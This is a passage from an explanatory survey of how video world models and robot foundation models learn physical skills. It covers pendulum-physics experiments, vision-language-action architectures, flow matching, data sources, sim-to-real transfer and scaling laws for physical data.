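These benchmarks test general-purpose generators on whatever their training happened to cover. Li and colleagues asked whether a generator could learn a physical law if its training videos followed that law exactly. They fine-tuned six generators on 5,206 simulated videos of lamps hanging from ceilings during earthquakes. The training penalised errors in the picture but included no equation of motion.

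A swinging lamp gives a precise test because a wide swing takes slightly longer than a narrow one. For a swing of θ radians to each side, the period is approximately

*T*(θ) ≈ *T*₀(1 + θ²/16),

where *T*₀ is the period of a very small swing. The exact formula makes a 60° swing 7.1% slower than a 10° one. This effect was hard to learn from the training videos, because it accounted for only 0.74% of the squared movement. Yet when the researchers showed the models two seconds of a true swing, five of the six reproduced it.

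To check whether the models were copying the rhythm of the two seconds they had just seen, the researchers replaced those seconds with an artificial swing whose period did not depend on its width. Most of the effect remained. Four of the models also handled lamps with shorter and longer rods than any in training. They did not fall back on the nearest length they had seen, which Kang's account of copying predicts they would do.

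The researchers also trained two models without a pretrained video generator, and these matched the ordinary lamp videos more closely than the adapted generators did. But when a scene contained three lamps, these two models merged the lamps into one, while all six adapted generators kept them separate. The generators had apparently learned something from pretraining on ordinary video that carried over to new scenes, but they had not learned this kind of motion from it, since none produced a normal swing before fine-tuning.

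Some failures came from missing information about the current state rather than a failure to learn the physical law. Given a single picture of a lamp held at 60°, the Hunyuan generator left the lamp motionless. Given two seconds of video of the lamp moving, it produced the correct swing. Sudden events were harder. When a rocking block hit the floor, the generated block lost only about 31% as much speed as it should have.

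This result weakens the argument that models cannot learn physical laws by predicting pixels. LeCun is right that a pixel predictor devotes capacity to irrelevant detail, but these models still learned a very small physical effect. However, the result covers only a few mechanical systems with clean simulated data, and internet video lacks controlled conditions and a known equation behind every clip.

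### Worlds that a player can steer

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate scenes that a player can explore, and the original learned how from video with no record of anyone's actions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains the method. Developers first train an encoder and decoder to compress and restore video. They then train one network to infer a code *a*<sub>t</sub> for what changed between frames, and another to predict the next compressed frame from the current one and the code:

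*z*<sub>t+1</sub> = *F*(*z*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>)

During play, the user supplies the code. A given code has a consistent effect, such as moving a character to the right, but need not correspond to any physical action. Genie therefore recovers the link between a choice and its result, which recordings leave out, but it still has no information about the force behind a movement, which is also missing from recordings.

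Generated worlds tend to drift because each new stretch of video starts from the model's own output. In the lamp experiments, the average error grew almost in proportion to the number of two-second stretches. Replacing the generated history with true frames removed 61–76% of the error in the stretches after the first. When Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025, it said the generated worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes. That is long enough to practise walking through a room, but not a day's work in a warehouse.

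Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford and co-founder of World Labs, centres her research on world models. Her essay *From Words to Worlds* (2025) argues that AI needs spatial intelligence and that language models lack grounding in physical reality. She wants world models to generate geometrically and physically consistent scenes, accept many kinds of input, and respond to actions. LeCun also wants models that predict the results of actions, but he thinks generating the whole scene is usually unnecessary.

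The two programmes suit different purposes. A person exploring a virtual house needs to see the wallpaper, while a robot reaching for a cup usually doesn't. Fei-Fei Li's approach also faces the problem that Gao and colleagues measured. Objects in a scene can fall at the wrong rate even when the scene looks right, so a robot that practised there would learn the wrong timing.

Pezzulo and colleagues raise a broader objection to learning from data that someone else selected. Like Moravec, they hold that abstract thought rests on older abilities for sensing and acting. Brain circuits for navigation also help rats track the pitch of a sound, and people use them to compare others' popularity and competence, so spatial learning plausibly contributes to human reasoning. But they also report that these circuits are largely organised before the animal explores anything, and that movement then calibrates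 them. Some of the apparent benefit of having a body may therefore come from evolved wiring, which a developer might be able to imitate without giving the system a long period of physical experience.

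## How robots are trained, and what they take from text and images

Most developers of general-purpose robots start with a vision-language model, pretrained on text and images from the web, and train it further until it can output movements. The result is called a vision-language-action model. Because web pretraining comes first, researchers can leave it out and measure how much worse the robot performs.

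### One instruction, from camera to movement

Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot to put the cup on the shelf. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that would handle the request as follows:

1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply current and recent pictures. The robot also supplies the angles of its joints.
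2. An encoder turns the pictures into vectors that a network of 4 billion parameters can process alongside the words of the instruction.
3. A planning model with the same design breaks the instruction into subtasks, such as "pick up the cup". An image generator can also draw what the cameras should see a few seconds later, with the gripper closed around the cup.
4. A smaller network, the action expert, reads the internal vectors of the large one and outputs the next 50 commands for the arms. This is an action chunk, and on most of the robots it covers one second.
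5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands. The model then produces a new chunk from new pictures.

If the cup slides while the gripper is closing, the model can correct for it in the next chunk, a third to half a second later. It has no touch sensors, so it has to detect the slip from the pictures and joint angles.

### Movements as tokens

A language model outputs tokens, so the simplest way to make it move a robot is to turn movements into tokens too. Google DeepMind's RT-2 did this in 2023. The Astribot Team's *Mind to Hand* (2025) explains the usual method, which divides the range of each number in a command into 256 equal bins. If the gripper can move up to 5 cm forwards or backwards in one step, each bin is about 0.4 mm wide, and moving 2 cm forwards becomes token 180. Developers can then train the model on movements as they would on text.

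The drawback is that a command of seven numbers for each of 50 steps takes 350 tokens, which the model has to generate one after another while the robot waits. FAST uses fewer tokens by describing the whole sequence as a sum of a few waves, much as JPEG compresses a photograph. *Mind to Hand* instead builds a library of common movements, such as 150 for the left arm, and gives each one a token. The Astribot team argues that this is safer because every token in the library stands for a movement the arm can make, whereas a wrong FAST token may not decode into a usable movement.

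### Movements from noise

The action expert uses flow matching, as many video generators do, but produces movements instead of pictures. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, applied it to robot arms. Training mixes a chunk *A* from the robot data with random noise ε:

*A*<sup>τ</sup> = τ*A* + (1 − τ)ε

The number τ runs from 0, where the mixture is pure noise, to 1, where it is the real movement. The training algorithm then minimises

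*L*(θ) = E ‖*v*<sub>θ</sub>(*A*<sup>τ</sup>, *o*) − (*A* − ε)‖².

Here *o* is the observation, which consists of the pictures, the instruction and the joint angles. *v*<sub>θ</sub> is the network's output and θ stands for its weights. The bars with the 2 mean the sum of the squared differences, and E means the average over training examples, noise and values of τ. The network therefore learns the direction from the noise to the right movement. (Black and colleagues print the target as ε − *A*, but their own rule for generating movements needs *A* − ε.)

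To act, the model starts from fresh noise and takes small steps of size δ:

*A*<sup>τ+δ</sup> = *A*<sup>τ</sup> + δ*v*<sub>θ</sub>(*A*<sup>τ</sup>, *o*)

Suppose the chunk were a single number, the right movement were 4 cm and the starting noise were −1. The correct direction is 4 − (−1) = 5. Each of five steps of size 0.2 adds 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the number goes from −1 through 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 4. π0.7 also takes five steps, but it adjusts all 50 commands at once, which is much faster than generating hundreds of tokens. Different starting noise can lead to different movements, such as reaching around a bottle on either side.

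Many developers now use both methods. Ai and colleagues train the large network on FAST tokens and the action expert with flow matching, and they stop the expert's errors from changing the large network's weights. *π*0.6* (2025) describes the same arrangement for an earlier model from the company. One reason for this caution, according to *Mind to Hand*, is that training a vision-language model directly on continuous movements can make it worse at interpreting instructions. This suggests that the robot benefits from what the model learned from the web, and that training on movements can easily damage it.

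### Four sources of physical data

All of this requires examples of movement in a form that a robot can copy. The web doesn't supply these, so developers get them in four main ways.

| Source | What it records | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The robot's own pictures, joint angles and commands | Often force and touch; most mistakes and recoveries | A robot and a skilled person for every hour |
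| Egocentric data | People's hands at work in many real places | Force, and commands that fit a robot | A camera and a person, but no robot |
| Simulation | Every position and force the program computes | Whatever the program leaves out or gets wrong | Building the scenes, then computing time |
| The robot's own practice | The results of its own attempts, including failures | Tasks it can't yet do at all | Robot time, wear, and people to reset and label |

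Teleoperation gives the most direct match between what a robot senses and what it should do, but collecting the data takes many hours. Black and colleagues trained π0 on over 10,000 hours of robot data, covering seven kinds of robot and 68 tasks. A person who steered a robot for 2,000 hours a year would need at least five years to produce that much, not counting the time spent resetting the task between attempts. In China, state-run centres do some of this collecting. Black and colleagues also point out that good demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a model trained only on them doesn't learn how to recover from mistakes.

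Egocentric data is cheaper and more varied, since people can wear a camera while doing work they would have done anyway. It is hard to apply to robots because a human hand has five fingers and a sense of touch, while most of these robots have a gripper with two flat jaws. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that models become able to transfer skills from human video to robots as pretraining covers a wider range of scenes, tasks and robot bodies. If that holds up, egocentric recordings should become more useful as robot data becomes more varied.

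Differences between robots' bodies are less of an obstacle to transferring skills than one might expect, and much of what one robot learns about cloth can be useful to another. Ai and colleagues had the model π0.7 fold a T-shirt with a pair of long, heavy industrial arms, though its training data had no examples of those arms folding laundry. Copying the movements of the lighter arms that supplied much of the data wouldn't have worked, because those arms would approach the shirt differently. The model did about as well as expert operators on their first attempts at steering the same arms.

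A robot's own practice supplies the failures that demonstrations lack, but a model that copies everything will copy the failures too. To train π0.7, Ai and colleagues label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot is given a task, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a fast time. The researchers also trained one version without these labels and another without the recordings from earlier models' test runs. Both did worse than the full model at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, especially in successes per hour. Practice therefore taught this robot something that demonstrations hadn't. But some of the recordings came from specialist models that had already used reinforcement learning on these same tasks, so the result is weaker evidence about how π0.7 would learn a new one.

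### Why simulated skills fail on contact

Training in simulation could avoid these difficulties, because a program can run thousands of robots at once, restart any of them instantly and track exactly where everything is. But simulators have trouble modeling contact between objects.

A one-millimetre error in the simulator stays roughly a millimetre while an arm moves through empty space, but when a peg reaches a hole, the same error determines whether it goes in or jams. The force between two hard objects can also jump from zero to a large value in less than one simulation step, so the simulator has to approximate it, for instance by treating the surfaces as very stiff springs. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it rewards whatever works in the simulator, including grips that hold only because the approximation is wrong.

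A skill learned in simulation can fail if the simulator gets friction wrong. A 300-gram cup weighs about 2.9 newtons. Two fingers that each press on it with a force *N* can hold up to 2μ*N*, where μ measures how much the surfaces grip each other. If the simulator sets μ to 0.6, pressing with 3 newtons per finger can hold 3.6 newtons, so the controller may learn to press no harder. If the real cup is wet and μ is 0.3, the same press can hold only 1.8 newtons, and the cup falls.

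The standard remedy, domain randomisation, is to vary the simulator instead of trying to make it exactly right. Developers draw a new set of physical properties ξ for each attempt, such as friction, mass, lighting and the delay in the motors, and look for the weights θ that do best on average:

maximise over θ: E<sub>ξ∼p</sub>[*R*(θ, ξ)]

*R* is the reward for the attempt and *p* is the range of properties the developers have chosen. If μ varies from 0.3 to 0.8, a press of 3 newtons now fails in some attempts. The controller can learn to always press with at least 4.9 newtons, which holds the cup even at the lowest friction but may crush a paper one. If it can detect slips, it can instead learn to start gently and tighten its grip as needed. The second response is better because the controller measures the cup it is holding, which randomisation encourages.

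OpenAI used an automated form of this method in 2019 to train a robot hand entirely in simulation. The hand could then turn the faces of a real Rubik's Cube, though it failed on most of the hardest scrambles. Contact skills can therefore transfer from simulation to a real robot, but randomisation varies only the properties that the simulator includes. If the simulator doesn't include dried jam, no friction setting will make a lid stick and then suddenly come loose. *Physical AI* describes two methods that complement randomisation, calibrating the simulator against a real robot and training on simulated and real data together, but both require real data.

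### What the web contributes

RT-2 is evidence for starting from web data. Its developers trained a vision-language model on robot movements and web data together. The model could pick up a rock when asked for an improvised hammer, although no robot demonstration had covered that request. It had learned what hammers are for from web data and how to pick things up from robot data.

Two studies measured how much the web stage matters to ordinary performance, which an example like this doesn't show. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, trained the same network on the same robot data, once starting from a pretrained vision-language model and once from random weights. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, made the same comparison with other models. Both teams tested only in simulation.

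| Test | Study | With web pretraining | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long tabletop tasks (Libero-10) | Lin and colleagues | 92.4% | 66.6% |
| Picking up and stacking objects (SimplerBridge) | Lin and colleagues | 45.8% | 19.4% |
| 24 household tasks with a humanoid (RoboCasa) | Lin and colleagues | 49.5% | 20.3% |
| Picking up and stacking objects (SimplerBridge) | Zhang and colleagues | 48.0% | 15.8% |
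| Tasks completed in a row, out of five (Calvin) | Zhang and colleagues | 3.86 | 1.38 |

These differences are large, and Zhang and colleagues found drops of similar size when they repeated the test with two other pretrained models. But the gap narrowed on all three of Lin's tests when the researchers replaced the simple output layer with a larger action network. On the household tasks, it fell from 29 percentage points to 22. A better action network could therefore supply some of what the web stage supplied.

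The comparison also favours pretraining because the untrained networks started with billions of random weights and had only a benchmark's own robot data to learn from, which makes a network of that size hard to train. Black and colleagues built a fairer rival for π0, with 470 million parameters and several changes that helped it learn without web pretraining. But π0 is seven times larger, so any advantage over this rival could come from size as well as pretraining. None of these studies shows what happens when robot data is plentiful, and the company Generalist trains its models from scratch on physical data. The safest reading is that web pretraining helps a great deal when robot data is scarce, as it was in every experiment in the table.

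It is less clear what robots gain from web data. If they gained general intelligence, better vision-language models should make better robot controllers. Zhang and colleagues compared nine models and found this on only one of three tests. The correlation between a model's general ability and its success as a robot controller was 0.84 on Calvin, but −0.36 on SimplerBridge and −0.19 on Libero. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored highest on SimplerBridge. Nine models are too few to establish that the true correlation is negative, and the researchers had to estimate the general ability of some models from different tests. Still, if general ability were the main thing a robot needs, it should have correlated with success on more than one test.

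Training a model to answer questions about robots didn't make it much better at controlling them either. Zhang and colleagues trained one on 667,000 questions and answers about robot recordings, such as whether an attempt would succeed. Its score on such questions improved by 60%, but its performance as a controller on Calvin fell slightly, from 3.86 to 3.76. Lin and colleagues found that training on questions about space, planning and events raised success on the tabletop tasks by up to 4 percentage points but lowered it on SimplerBridge by up to 8.

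Most of the mismatch seems to lie in vision. When Zhang and colleagues froze the part of the model that processes pictures, so that robot training couldn't change it, the Calvin score fell by a quarter or more for every model they tried. Freezing the vectors for words made almost no difference. The scores may have fallen because the models had rarely seen simulated scenes, so the researchers gave one model extra training on movements paired with real photographs. They then froze its vision during robot training, and its success on SimplerBridge rose from 27.6% to 45.7%, but only if the extra training had been allowed to change the vision part. A robot needs to know where the rim of a cup is to within a few millimetres, a detail that people don't need when describing a photograph and that captions almost never mention.

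In a further experiment, *LA4VLA* (2026) masked the robot's cameras and pretrained a controller to predict movements from only the instruction and the robot's state, before the usual training on the task. The resulting controllers succeeded more often than both controllers without this stage and controllers pretrained in the normal way with pictures. Adding pictures after or alongside this stage improved them further. This suggests that part of what a robot has to learn is how words such as "lift" and "push" correspond to movements, and that pictures can distract from it. But the controller still learns this link from robot recordings, which supply the movements that match the words.

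Recent robot models from Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind build on web pretraining, but the two companies have said little about how the models would perform without it. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 starts from Google's Gemma 3 and continues to train on web data during robot training. The closest thing to a test of its web knowledge comes from the image generator that draws its goals, which also learned from web pictures and video. With these goal images, π0.7 was better at unusual requests, such as picking up an object one would use to eat soup. Web data therefore helps the robot choose the spoon, but how well it holds the spoon depends on the action expert and its robot data.

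Google DeepMind follows the same order. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes taking Gemini 2.0 and adding robot-specific training. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced a successor that controls a whole humanoid, including walking and crouching, and can tie knots with a five-fingered hand. A smaller version, which builds on the Gemma models according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples. These are the company's own claims, and the announcement includes no comparison with a model not trained on web data. Even so, 200 examples is small compared with the hours that π0 needed, though the model still needs some examples to adapt to a new robot.

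### Language models in charge of a robot

Giving a general language model control of a robot with no robot training is a stricter test of what text and images provide. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 control a small two-wheeled robot with a camera. After each picture, the model could drive the robot forwards or backwards for a chosen time or turn it by a chosen angle. It kept all the earlier pictures and its own notes.

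Its first task was to find and touch a toy penguin, which it did in four of five attempts. In the fifth, the robot got stuck against a table leg that it had no sensor to feel. The second task was to knock the penguin over. The model did this twice, found the penguin but failed to topple it once, and did not find it in the other two attempts.

The individual runs are more informative than the scores. In one, the robot drove so far forward that the penguin left the picture, and the model correctly inferred that the penguin was now to the left. In another, the robot hit the penguin, backed away to check whether it had fallen, found it still standing and hit it again. But the model also tended to drive the robot forward before lining it up, so the robot approached in a spiral. On one occasion, the model lost track of the penguin beside the robot and headed for a different one across the room.

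Spinelli and Martins take this as evidence against the view that physical understanding requires a body. It does count against the strongest form of that view, since a model with no body of its own kept track of an object it could no longer see. But four successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. OpenAI also hasn't published a full account of GPT-5.1's training data, so it is hard to check the claim that the model had never trained in a simulated environment. And the task required little motor control from the model, because the robot's own software turned "forward for two seconds" into motion.

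Results were worse on harder errands. Butter-Bench, a 2025 test by the company Andon Labs, put language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner and asked them to deliver butter. They had to find the right package, notice if the recipient had moved, and wait until the recipient had taken the butter. The best model scored 40%, while people who steered the same robot averaged 95%. The models had the most trouble planning routes of several steps and understanding what the people around them expected. Neither requires dexterity, so a lack of dexterity can't explain this gap. Extra training in reasoning about physical tasks didn't raise the scores, which suggests that the models didn't fail for lack of the usual kind of robot-related training.

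In Anthropic's Project Fetch, also from 2025, people stayed in charge and the language model helped them write the software. Two teams of four employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Anthropic's model Claude completed seven of eight tasks and worked about twice as fast as the other team, which completed six. The Claude team's robot could find the ball and push it around autonomously, but couldn't reliably bring it back. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, which involves reading documentation and writing code.

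Much stronger models have replaced all the ones in these tests, so the scores are probably a poor guide to what a language model could do with a robot today. But Google DeepMind's current system still divides the work, with one model planning and another controlling the robot's movements. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call the planner a "high-level brain", and it can use Google Search while the robot works.

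### Which depends on which

Robots currently rely on text far more than language models rely on data from robots. Animals and children learn to act on the world first, and children later attach language to what they have learned. Pezzulo and colleagues point out that training robots on text first reverses this order. They regard the reversal as a weakness of current robots, but explain that no other kind of data exists in such quantity. The training order therefore reflects which data is plentiful, and doesn't show that language is the natural foundation for movement.

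A robot's training doesn't have to start with physical experience. A robot can learn from captions what a cup is, which objects belong on shelves and that one should open a cupboard before reaching into it, and only later learn to move its arm. Verbal instructions can also help a robot do a task it hasn't trained on. Ai and colleagues talked π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, then used the instructions to train its planner so that the robot could do the task without a coach. This worked because π0.7 could already grasp, pull and place things. Coaching of this kind requires that the robot can do every step and that the coach can put each one into words.

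How hard to press on a wet cup and exactly when to let go of it both fail the second condition. Developers get this information from demonstrations and practice, and every controller described here needed at least one of the two. That supports the claim that physical experience is necessary for physical tasks, at least with current methods. These experiments didn't test whether learning to hold a cup would make the underlying language model any better at algebra or law. They all studied transfer from web data to robot control, and measured only the robot's performance.

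## How robot skill grows with physical data

Every robot controller in the previous section needed demonstrations or practice, so it matters how much more skilled a robot becomes with another thousand hours of data. Developers of language models use scaling laws to answer the same question about text. Several robotics companies now say they have found scaling laws for physical data too, which would let them estimate in advance how much data a robot needs for a job.

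### What a scaling law predicts

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which the company published in November 2025, uses the formula

*L*(*D*) = (*D*<sub>c</sub> / *D*)<sup>α</sup>.

*D* is the amount of pretraining data. *L* is the model's error in predicting the movements in new recordings of a task, measured after further training on that task. The exponent α determines how quickly the error falls as *D* grows, and *D*<sub>c</sub> is the amount of data at which the formula gives an error of 1.

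Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2<sup>−α</sup>. If α were 0.1, this factor would be 0.933, so each doubling would cut the error by about 7%. Halving the error would take 2<sup>1/α</sup> = 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times as much data.

| α (illustrative) | Cut in error from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% | 1,048,576 times as much |
| 0.1 | 7% | 1,024 times as much |
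| 0.2 | 13% | 32 times as much |
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times as much |

Generalist had 270,000 hours of data in November 2025 and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, it would double its data in about six months. But if error falls as a power law with an exponent of 0.1, halving it takes 1,024 times as much data, which Generalist would need more than 500 years to collect at the same rate. Its collection was speeding up, but with an exponent that small, collecting more of the same data would soon stop being a practical way to halve the error.

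A low prediction error also doesn't guarantee that a robot will succeed. The error measures how far the predicted movements are from the recorded ones, averaged over many moments, and in many of these the arm is just moving through empty space. A model could predict those movements almost perfectly and still close the gripper a centimetre short of the lid. A model with a large error may also still pick up a bottle, for example by reaching around the left side when the person in the recording reached around the right.

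Results for DYNA-2, a model from the company Dyna Robotics, show that prediction error and task performance can change at very different rates. According to gmagazine, the model's prediction error fell in proportion to *D*<sup>−0.018</sup>, where *D* is the amount of data, so a thousand times as much data cut the error by only about 12%. topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, reports that over the same range, from 1,000 to 1 million hours of human video, the model's score on 14 tasks rose from 20% to 53%. In its press release, Dyna Robotics (2026) said that robot performance improves "smoothly and predictably with every added hour". That may well be true of the average, but on one task, turning the key of a lockbox, the model scored 0% with up to 100,000 hours of video and 90% with a million.

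### Generalist's three models

Generalist has published the longest series of results on this question, all from its own tests. It reported that GEN-0 models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as they trained on more data, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study, gives this some support. A small network trained to roll a ball to a target didn't improve predictably with more demonstrations. With a larger network, failures fell along a clear power law as demonstrations increased.

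Generalist also tested whether general experience helps with particular jobs. It pretrained models on different amounts of data, then trained each one on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. Different people collected the pretraining data and the task data in entirely different places. More pretraining reduced the prediction error on all 16 sets and raised success rates on real robots, even with only 5.6 hours of task data. The best success rates, up to 99%, also required all the task data, more than 550 hours.

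GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with over half a million hours of pretraining data. The data came from people wearing recording devices as they worked, and none of it from robots. Generalist then adapted the model to each task with about an hour of robot data and reported these success rates:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
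| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The gap between no pretraining and GEN-0 is good evidence that physical data helps, because the version without pretraining had the same design. The gap between GEN-0 and GEN-1 is harder to interpret, because Generalist also improved its training methods, added reinforcement learning and changed how the model runs. It also says some tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

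Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that can attempt a task after one demonstration. Someone records a 3-to-12-second demonstration with a pair of handheld grippers and puts the recording into the model's 30-second memory. The robot then tries the task without further training. Across ten short tasks, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten training steps on five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations), the average rose to 83%.

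After ten training steps on opening a glass jar, Generalist's model could also twist the lids off cups and bottles it had never seen. The training changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%, which Generalist takes as a sign that the model mostly reorganises what it already knows. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how similar the model's earlier experience was to the test. When a robot used a dustpan to lift a block into a bowl, Generalist searched the text labels of about 1.9 million recorded scenes and found nothing closely similar, but a label such as "tidying the workshop" could easily leave out a relevant movement.

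These results suggest that a large amount of general physical data can greatly reduce the data a robot needs for each new task. However, Generalist calls the tasks it tested simple and says that skills learned from a single demonstration are brittle.

### What other teams measured

Other teams have varied the amount of data and published their methods in more detail. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used egocentric video and estimated people's hand positions. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used teleoperation recordings from two-armed robots. *UniWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined robot recordings with human video.

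| Study | Hours of data | Result as the data grew |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000, human | Average completion score on real tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.71 |
| Wu and colleagues | 3,000 to 20,000, robot | Success on 25 real tasks was still rising at the end |
| Chen and colleagues | 250 to 5,000, robot, with and without as much human video | Success on simulated tasks rose from 35% to 67% |

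The completion score in *EgoScale* gives partial credit. In its hardest task, a robot must draw liquid from one tube with a syringe and inject it into another, and just picking up the syringe earns 0.1. So a score of 0.71 doesn't mean the robot finished 71% of its attempts. The tasks were still demanding, and included separating one card from a tightly stacked deck. The robot had hands with 22 joints, and after pretraining it needed no more than 100 demonstrations per task.

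In *UniWAM*, adding human video to a small amount of robot data made the robot perform worse, and the video began to help only at about 1,000 hours. With the full dataset of about 5,000 hours each of human video and robot data, adding the video raised success in unfamiliar simulated scenes from 62.8% to 67.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model with little data struggles with the visual and physical differences between people and robots, while a model with more data can learn what they have in common.

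Both *EgoScale* and *UniWAM* report that prediction error falls in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the data. In *UniWAM* the line is

*L*(*D*) ≈ 0.03205 − 0.00302 ln *D*,

with *D* in hours. At 10,000 hours this gives an error of about 0.004. But at about 41,000 hours it reaches zero, and beyond that the predicted error would be negative, which is impossible. The line therefore has to flatten before the data has grown much more than fourfold. *EgoScale* prints a similar formula that would already give a negative error at 20,000 hours, unless *D* stands for thousands of hours. Both lines fit their data points very closely, but they can't tell a company what ten times as much data would buy.

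In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sebastian Sartor and Neil Thompson combined results from 327 papers and found that robot performance improves roughly as a power law with data, model size and computing power, and faster than performance on language tasks. They also described current performance as often moderate to poor. Researchers are less likely to publish an experiment in which more data made no difference, so a survey like this may overstate how fast robots improve.

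### Fine tolerances take far more data

Xu and colleagues measured how much harder it is to learn a precise skill than a rough one. They had a simulated robot arm learn to put a square peg into a square hole by copying demonstrations, and they varied the clearance. Doubling the number of demonstrations cut the failure rate by about 39% with 10 mm of clearance, but by only 12% with 4 mm.

They then fitted a formula for the number of demonstrations *N* that the robot needs to reach a chosen success rate at clearance *P*:

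log *N* = *m* / (*P* − *c*) + *n*.

The constants *m* and *n* depend on the success rate. The constant *c* is the smallest clearance the system could ever manage, and here it was 2.35 mm. As *P* approaches *c*, the denominator approaches zero and the number of demonstrations grows extremely fast. Their fitted constants give these numbers, taking the logarithm to base 2, the base that makes the paper's two sets of fits agree:

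| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | About 430 | About 2,300 |
| 4 mm | About 7,300 | Nearly 30 million |

The last number is extrapolated far beyond the amount of data the researchers trained on, so it is only a sign that collecting more of the same demonstrations would be hopeless. Other changes helped much more. The original demonstrations came from a cautious program that realigned the peg twice before inserting it. The researchers replaced it with a program that went straight in. Only about half of its attempts at 5 mm succeeded, but training on just the successful ones lowered *c* from 2.35 mm to 1.27 mm, probably because the demonstrations were less ambiguous. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised *c* to 3.85 mm.

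These experiments covered only simulated robots that learned by copying. A robot that could also practise, or feel the peg touch the edge of the hole, might need much less data. Still, the results are good reason to doubt that a single scaling law applies to all physical work. Tossing shirts into a basket and fitting a connector inside a phone could have very different scaling exponents, even on the same robot.

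### Why new places can teach more than repetition

Suppose a robot learns to put cups on a shelf from 1,000 demonstrations in one kitchen, where the shelf is always above a kettle. The robot can do well by moving the cup towards the kettle. Another 1,000 demonstrations in that kitchen wouldn't correct this, but even a few in a kitchen without a kettle would.

Lin, Hu and colleagues tested this idea in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) by varying the number of environments, objects and demonstrations in the training data. According to Xu and colleagues, performance with new environments and objects followed a power law in the number of training environments and objects, and this variety mattered far more than the number of demonstrations in a fixed setting. Once a robot had enough demonstrations in one place, more barely helped. Four people collected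 enough varied data in an afternoon for robots to succeed about 90% of the time at two tasks in new places with new objects.

A model's success in familiar scenes can be a poor predictor of its success in unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues compared models trained on a benchmark's tasks only in tidy simulated scenes. When the backgrounds and table heights changed and clutter was added, UniWAM's success rate on the same tasks fell from 75% to 68%. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 fell from 71% to 46%, and FastWAM fell from 70% to 1%.

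Generalist likewise says that the quality and diversity of data matter more than volume. Its published comparison of eight pretraining datasets is weak evidence for this, because the highest and lowest prediction errors on dexterity tasks differed by only about 5% and the comparison doesn't separate variety from volume. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a company's report on its own model, says that the model can do many tasks in unfamiliar places without extra training, after training on over 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld devices in a wide range of environments.

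*Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) points out that covering varied physical conditions takes a lot of data because the conditions multiply. Ten cups, ten kinds of lighting and ten shelf heights make 1,000 combinations. A model doesn't need to see all of them if it can learn about each condition separately, but this often fails in physical tasks. For example, a glossy cup may be hard to see under a bright lamp but not under other lighting.

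Nie and colleagues propose storing new skills outside the model's weights. Their system uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to work out from a few demonstrations what each step should achieve, and saves the steps in a library. In a new scene, it measures where everything is, recalculates the movements and checks the result of each step. On LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks with altered lighting, camera angles and layouts, it succeeded 92.4% of the time. UniWAM, trained on roughly 10,000 hours of human and robot data, scored 92.6%. If this result carried over to real robots, they might need far less data for each new task and place. The system still depends on tools for grasping and moving, though, and some of these may have been trained on physical data.

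More variety can also make a precise skill harder to learn. When Xu and colleagues stopped varying the sizes and angles of the peg and hole and varied only their starting positions, the smallest possible clearance fell from 2.35 mm to 1.00 mm. A factory that inserts the same connector all day may therefore gain more from repetition at its own workbench than from recordings of many kitchens, which a household robot does need.

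How much data from one place helps in another also depends on the robot. Wu and colleagues tested Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 on four kinds of robot. It succeeded in 14% of attempts on the kind that appeared often in its pretraining data, and in 3% to 6% on the others.

A small amount of matching data can close much of this gap. Zheng and colleagues added a training stage with 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data, recorded from similar camera positions. The robot could then learn to fold a shirt, with an 88% success rate, from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. Models trained without this stage failed, and so did models trained without the 20,000 hours of general video. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) claims that its model, DreamZero, can adapt to a different robot with 30 minutes of data. In these tests, general experience from many places can evidently provide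 most of what a robot needs to learn, with a little data from the particular robot and task providing the rest. The tests don't show whether a competitor could easily get that robot and task data.

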